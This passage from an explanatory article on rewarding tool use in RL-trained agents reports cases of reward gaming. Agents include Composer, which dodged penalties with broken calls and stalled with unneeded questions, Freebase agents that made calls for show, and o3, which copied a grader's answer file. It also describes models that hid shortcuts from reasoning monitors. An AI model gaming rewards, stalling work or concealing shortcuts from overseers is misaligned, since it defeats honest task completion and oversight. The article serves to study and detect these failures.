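and adds this, with a weight of 0.2, to every correct rollout that used the tool. If the tools in rollouts A to D were optional, two of the three rollouts with tools would be correct and the one without would be wrong. The difference is 0.67, so A and B would each gain 0.13.

The bonus stops once two rollouts in a group succeed without the tool, so it needs no schedule for withdrawal. But chance can easily skew a comparison of only eight rollouts. If four of them use a tool that makes no difference, and every rollout has a 20% chance of success, the comparison still favours the tool in 32% of groups. Guo and colleagues also reward any correct rollout that uses an optional tool, whether or not the tool helped, which weakens the selection for useful tools.

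The agent kept cropping after it had found the answer, and tried repeated rotations to collect the credit for using required tools. Guo and colleagues therefore subtract 0.5 for each of three faults: using more than one extra turn, cropping the wrong area before answering correctly, and changing the orientation of an image that needs no tool. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model performs when trained without the tool rewards or without the penalties. MVToolBench requires several tools per question, V* requires finding small details, and the last column covers reading text in vertically flipped images.

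| Training | MVToolBench | V* | Flipped text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 26.6 | 71.7 | 35.8 |
| Full reward | 60.1 | 83.7 | 67.4 |
| Without tool rewards | 50.7 | 78.5 | 61.5 |
| Without penalties | 55.9 | 71.2 | 66.3 |

The tool rewards added 9.4 points on MVToolBench, but the agent made most of its gain over supervised training without them. The ablation removes the rewards for required and optional tools together, so it does not show whether the optional-tool bonus helped. The agent earned more reward from optional tools as training went on, but that would happen with any bonus it learned to collect.

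### Which behaviour outlasts its bonus

The best evidence that agents can keep using tools after the reward for doing so ends comes from Dong and colleagues, whose agent went through an entire second stage of training without that reward. SPEAR's models also kept calling the interpreter without a bonus, though for only 100 steps. Kimi K2.5's limit on critical steps still favours delegation after the bonuses end, so it is unclear whether delegation would last without that limit. Guo and colleagues do not report withdrawing CodeVision's bonuses.

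Mini-o3, by contrast, nearly stopped calling tools on the spatial questions of Kim and colleagues. It made calls in only a fifth of rollouts at the start, although it had averaged 5.5 calls per question in its original training, according to Dong and colleagues. The difference probably lies in how much the tool helps. Turning a page the right way up makes it much easier to read, so a reward for correct answers keeps an agent doing it. Mini-o3 seems not to have needed a closer look for most of the spatial questions it could answer.

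Before ending a bonus for tool calls, a designer can estimate whether the agent will keep making them by testing it with its tools blocked. If accuracy drops sharply, the reward for correct answers already gives the agent a reason to keep using the tools. If accuracy hardly changes, the agent will probably stop using them, with little loss of accuracy on those tasks.

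## How trained agents game these rewards

Some failures follow directly from the reward formula, such as giving up early to avoid a penalty for tool calls. Agents have also learned to exploit gaps in how the training software determines which rollouts count, what qualifies as evidence that a tool helped, and which parts of the output a grader reads.

### Rollouts that escape the penalty

Cursor trains its programming agent Composer partly on live use. The company releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and can release the next version about five hours later (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

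At first, the software discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward.

Discarding a rollout because it contains a broken call has the same effect on the update as giving it an advantage of zero. On a hard task, zero is higher than the average advantage of an honest attempt. Suppose the baseline is the average success rate over all requests, 50%. On a task that the agent completes 10% of the time, an attempt has an average advantage of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so training makes attempts less likely and broken calls more likely. On a task with a success rate of 90%, an attempt averages +0.4, so broken calls become rarer.

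The example assumes that the baseline comes from other tasks, which is hard to avoid with live requests because the agent normally attempts each one only once. In a GRPO group, the baseline comes from the same task. If the software removes invalid rollouts before calculating the mean, the remaining advantages sum to zero, so on average training doesn't favour broken calls over attempts.

Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns 0 in the example above, its advantage is −0.5, which is worse than the −0.4 for an attempt. An attempt is then the better choice whenever it has any chance of success.

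Composer also learned to avoid editing. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes to a user's code. Because a bad edit could lower the reward and not editing carried no such risk, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it could not simply penalise questions. The problem was that the reward kept encouraging questions no matter how rarely the agent edited. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the editing rate was falling, and changed the reward to stabilise it.

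Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done. The broken calls show a limit to this argument. Users presumably noticed them, but the software discarded the examples that contained them, so the users' dissatisfaction never affected the reward.

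### Calls made for show

An agent can also call tools and ignore the results. Suppose rollout A, which answered correctly after three searches, would have given the same answer whatever the searches returned. A reward for format and correctness gives it the same full score as if it had used the results.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. They limit the term to tools that retrieve information, because the effect of running code is usually visible in the answer. They say the agent may settle on one tool or a fixed pattern of calls, or its reasoning and answers may stay the same when someone changes what the tools return.

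To track the first sign, they measure how evenly the agent spreads its calls over $K$ tools:

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$. With four tools, equal use gives a score of 1. An agent that makes 97% of its calls to one tool and 1% to each of the others scores 0.12. The measure fell steadily during the training of DeepResearcher, an earlier agent that searches the open web. A low value is only a reason to look closer, because one tool may be the best source for most questions.

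In their remedy, the software gives every retrieved passage an identifier. Before reasoning further, the agent must state whether the last results were helpful and, if so, cite the passages it will use. Each such step earns +1 if the format is valid, the cited passages exist, and the citations match the verdict ("yes" with a citation, "no" without one). Otherwise the step earns −1. The citation reward is the average over these steps, or 0 if the agent never called a tool.

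On its own, this reward would encourage agents to make more tool calls just to collect it. An agent that searches once, declares the result unhelpful and cites nothing meets every condition and earns +1, while one that answers directly earns 0. The method therefore needs its other components, one of which tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence. When the agent has called a result helpful, the software degrades the cited passages and measures the probability of a "yes" again. The reward is $q - q'$, where $q$ is the original probability and $q'$ is the new one, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6. Another component rewards agreement between the final answer and the cited evidence. Training starts with more weight on these process rewards and gradually shifts it to the correctness of the answer.

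Ma and colleagues report that the method reduces tool-call hacking and performs strongly on several datasets. In their training curves, the spread of calls across tools varied widely at first, then settled at an intermediate value instead of collapsing. This is evidence that the agent kept using several tools, but not that it used their results, since an agent could spread its calls evenly and ignore everything the tools return.

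*Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) gives more direct evidence of tool calls made for show, from an experiment with blocked tools. Sun and Kazakov trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer multi-step questions with Freebase, a database that stores facts as relations between entities. Two of the agent's four kinds of call listed the relations that lead out of or into an entity, and the other two listed the entities at the other end of a relation.

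One reward gave equal weight to the final answer, valid syntax, queries that used the relations in a reference solution, and agreement between the agent's reasoning and its calls. After training, the agent made exactly one call per question. It always listed outgoing relations, because that is the only kind of call that never returns an empty result. The agent answered 32.5% of the 3,531 test questions correctly, but only one of its correct answers contained an entity that a tool had returned.

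Sun and Kazakov then gave the agent 16 attempts at each of 500 questions, with and without tools. The share it solved was 0.4 percentage points lower with tools, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Two other agents, which they had instead rewarded for varied calls with non-empty results, solved 11.4 and 14.2 points more with tools.

### Evidence the agent can write itself

Sun and Kazakov also tried to reward retrieval that contributes to the answer, without using a reference solution to check it. Their reward was

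$$R = 0.25\,r_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{retrieval}}$$

where $r_{\text{type}}$ encourages the agent to use all four kinds of call. The retrieval score is the share of calls that were productive, meaning that at least one entity they returned appears word for word in the agent's answer.

Training started from an agent that already made varied tool calls. The table shows its results on the test set. The exact-match column counts only responses that give the right answer and nothing else, while the next column also counts longer responses that contain it.

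| Step | Exact match | Contains the right answer | Exact match with a retrieved entity | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.4% | – | 3.8% | 3.0 |
| 250 | 39.5% | 46.1% | 9.6% | 3.0 |
| 300 | 0.0% | 12.1% | 0% | 1.0 |

For 250 steps, the reward seemed to work. The share of correct answers that included something the agent had retrieved rose at every measurement, then fell to zero within the next 50 steps. The same collapse occurred in all four runs, each with a different random seed.

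The number of correct answers with a retrieved entity grew by 205, from 133 to 338, but the total number of correct answers grew by only about 40. Most of the increase must have come from questions the agent could already answer, or from gaining some correct answers while losing others.

The agent writes the text that the retrieval score checks, so it can get the score meant for retrieval that supports the answer by copying retrieved text into its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Unproductive calls lower the score. If one of three calls is productive, the retrieval score is 1/3, and if the agent makes only that call, the score is 1. Sun and Kazakov describe the behaviour after the collapse as quoting once and stopping, which fits the drop from three calls to one. The right answer still appeared in 12.1% of the outputs, though never alone, as expected if the agent was pasting in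 text from the tool.

A designer could award the retrieval score only when the agent's answer is correct. This would remove the reward for copying a wrong entity, but not for making an unnecessary call that returns an answer the agent could have given without it.

Several other rewards failed in different ways. When only the answer earned a reward, none of the 3,531 outputs had a valid format. The reward for varied, non-empty tool calls worked at first, but by step 150 the agent was writing its calls inside its private reasoning, and by step 200 the software could no longer parse them. Making the penalty for moving away from the starting model five times as strong kept training stable beyond step 400.

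Sun and Kazakov produced the most accurate of the 7-billion-parameter agents by changing the training data. They collected 14,082 successful rollouts from the stabilised agent, fine-tuned the original model on them, and then trained it with the reward for varied calls but without the check on retrieved entities. This agent reached an exact-match score of 40.0% and did not collapse.

Sun and Kazakov suggest that the tool made these failures more likely. When a Python program fails, the error message identifies the faulty line, and a model has seen many such messages before. A failed Freebase query returns only an empty list, so the agent learns little about what to try next. Other systems with richer tools score higher on the same questions, but they also differ in their data and training, so, as Sun and Kazakov acknowledge, these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the tool.

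### Penalties that hide the behaviour

Training on a model's written reasoning can teach it to stop mentioning shortcuts that it still takes. Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model to estimate this effect, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

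If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious terms in the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that assigned the reward no longer had access to the model's reasoning. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the idea that pressure on the reasoning reduced those mentions, though the comparison covers only two runs.

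A penalty may teach a model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning while still taking them, even if the penalty isn't aimed at shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports on open models that learned to game their rewards. When training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, they still took shortcuts, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This is possibly because the starting model rarely writes about cheating, so the penalty discourages writing about cheating as well as cheating itself.

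Length penalties could also make reasoning less informative. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists them among the reasons to expect that reasoning will reveal less over time, because they push models to compress it. Composer 2's effort penalty, which counts thinking tokens, is one such penalty. The effect is not inevitable, since *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* reports that models learned to conceal their reasoning in some earlier experiments, but that it stayed readable in others despite similar pressure.

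### When training breaks down without gaming

An agent's accuracy can collapse suddenly even when it hasn't found a loophole in the reward. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied search agents rewarded only for the result. GRPO training of such agents often collapses, and the model produces random, meaningless tokens that earn no reward.

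Training starts to go wrong long before the reward falls. In one run, the probability the model assigned to its correct rollouts barely changed at first, while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, this probability declined even though the reward kept rising. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the updates became extremely large, and training collapsed.

Deng and colleagues trace the decline to wrong rollouts that begin well. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong rollouts opened with a search that returned the same documents as a correct rollout's search. GRPO discourages those searches along with the rest of the rollout. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but their effects on the model need not cancel, because low-probability tokens have a larger effect on the update and wrong rollouts contain many of them. If wrong and correct rollouts also have similar internal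 representations, an update against the wrong ones lowers the probability of the correct ones. The model then assigns lower probability to everything it writes, which makes the next update worse.

To test this, researchers took the model at different stages of training and applied a single GRPO update for one question at a time. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct rollouts less likely on more than half of the questions.

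The fix leaves the reward unchanged and adds a term to the training loss. This term takes effect only when an update lowers the probability of one of the agent's actions, and it applies only to the tokens responsible. Compared with ordinary GRPO, average performance on seven question-answering benchmarks rose by a relative 45.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Some of this gain reflects how badly the ordinary GRPO runs score once they have collapsed.

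The number of calls helps distinguish collapse caused by gaming from collapse caused by instability. In Deng and colleagues' runs, response length and the share of valid searches stayed almost constant while the model's uncertainty about each next token surged. In the Freebase experiment, calls fell from three to one and the agent settled into a fixed habit. The broken formatting in Sun and Kazakov's other run looks more like instability, since a stronger tie to the starting model delayed it even though the reward was unchanged. A designer who mistakes instability for gaming may keep adding components to the reward when the reward isn't the cause.

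### How often finished models take shortcuts

These cases all come from particular training runs. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 finished models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The models used files, a command line and Python for tasks such as analysing logs or building a small machine-learning pipeline. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven linked tasks. Software checked the results where the agent could not tamper with the check, and searched the record of the agent's actions for six kinds of exploit, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

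The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. With so few runs per model, a model with a measured rate of zero could still have a true rate of a few percent. Some models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took them more often on harder versions.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shares its architecture and pretraining with DeepSeek-V3, which took shortcuts in only 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, whereas V3's post-training relied mainly on supervised examples. Thaman treats the comparison as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with shortcuts, but the two models differ in all of their post-training. The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of tool-call penalties or any other reward component.

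One of the recorded shortcuts suggests how penalizing tool calls could make gaming worse. OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight tool calls. It found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them, using two calls. If the grader checked only the answer, a penalty of 0.1 per call would leave the copied answer with a reward of 0.8 and the honest one with 0.2. Under OTC, the copied answer would also set the lowest known call count at two, and the honest solution would then earn only 0.59 of the full reward.

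The most effective fix was to block access to such files and make similar changes to the environment. This cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, without making the models less successful, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The benchmark also counts a crashed or timed-out run as a failure, which closes the same loophole that Composer found in Cursor's training.

The models tested in the benchmark are no longer the latest. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026).

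### Noticing it during training

Plotting each reward component separately is the simplest safeguard, because the total can hide a collapse in one of them, such as correctness. When Sun and Kazakov's reward includes the retrieval score, the answer counts for only a quarter of the total, so an agent that never answers correctly can still earn up to 0.75. With a brevity reward, a growing number of short wrong answers can also keep the total high.

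These curves cover only the rollouts that the software scores. Composer's broken calls would not have appeared on any of them, because the software discarded those examples before scoring. A designer should also count the rollouts that the software drops and check whether they are concentrated on hard tasks.

At least one measure should stay out of the reward. In the Freebase experiment, the share of correct answers with a retrieved entity was a useful measure of grounding until training began to reward retrieved entities in the answer, after which it rose partly because of that reward. Google's count of suspicious terms similarly stopped being useful once training put pressure on the model's reasoning. Even without such pressure, reading the reasoning misses some exploits. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the runs with an exploit contained an explicit justification for it, so anyone relying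 on the reasoning would have missed more than a quarter of them.

Two tests of tool use are harder for an agent to pass without really using the tools. A designer can block the tools and see how far accuracy falls, or change what a tool returns and see whether the answer changes. Both work best on questions that the model can't answer from memory. Otherwise, an unchanged answer may only mean that the model correctly rejected the altered result.

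Tool calls should also be counted separately for correct and incorrect answers. Suppose an agent is trained with a penalty for tool calls. It answers 60% of questions correctly both before and after training, but its average number of calls per question falls from 2.4 to 1.4. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Agent | Calls when correct | Calls when wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
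| Before training | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Makes one call fewer on every question | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Gives up on hard questions | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Both trained agents have the same accuracy and average number of calls, but only the agent in the second row has become more efficient on the questions it can answer. The agent in the last row has stopped trying on the questions it can't answer, and would probably do worse than the other agent if those questions became slightly easier.

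It also helps to count how many calls returned a useful result, an empty result or an error, and how many the software couldn't parse. Breaking these counts down by function makes it easy to spot an agent that sends every call to the one function that never returns an empty list.

A designer can sometimes see which reward component is driving a behaviour before the behaviour becomes common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less frequent. A rough check is to compare the average reward of rollouts with and without a trait, using the rewards that the software already records. Suppose the trait is a long rollout and the penalty is 0.1 per call. A and D, which made three and four calls, have an average reward of 0.15, while B and C, which made one and none, have an average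 of 0.45. Each pair contains one correct answer, so the penalty accounts for the whole gap of 0.30. If the same comparison over thousands of rollouts showed that broken calls or unanswered questions scored above honest attempts at the same tasks, the designer could expect those behaviours to become more common and could repair the reward before they did.
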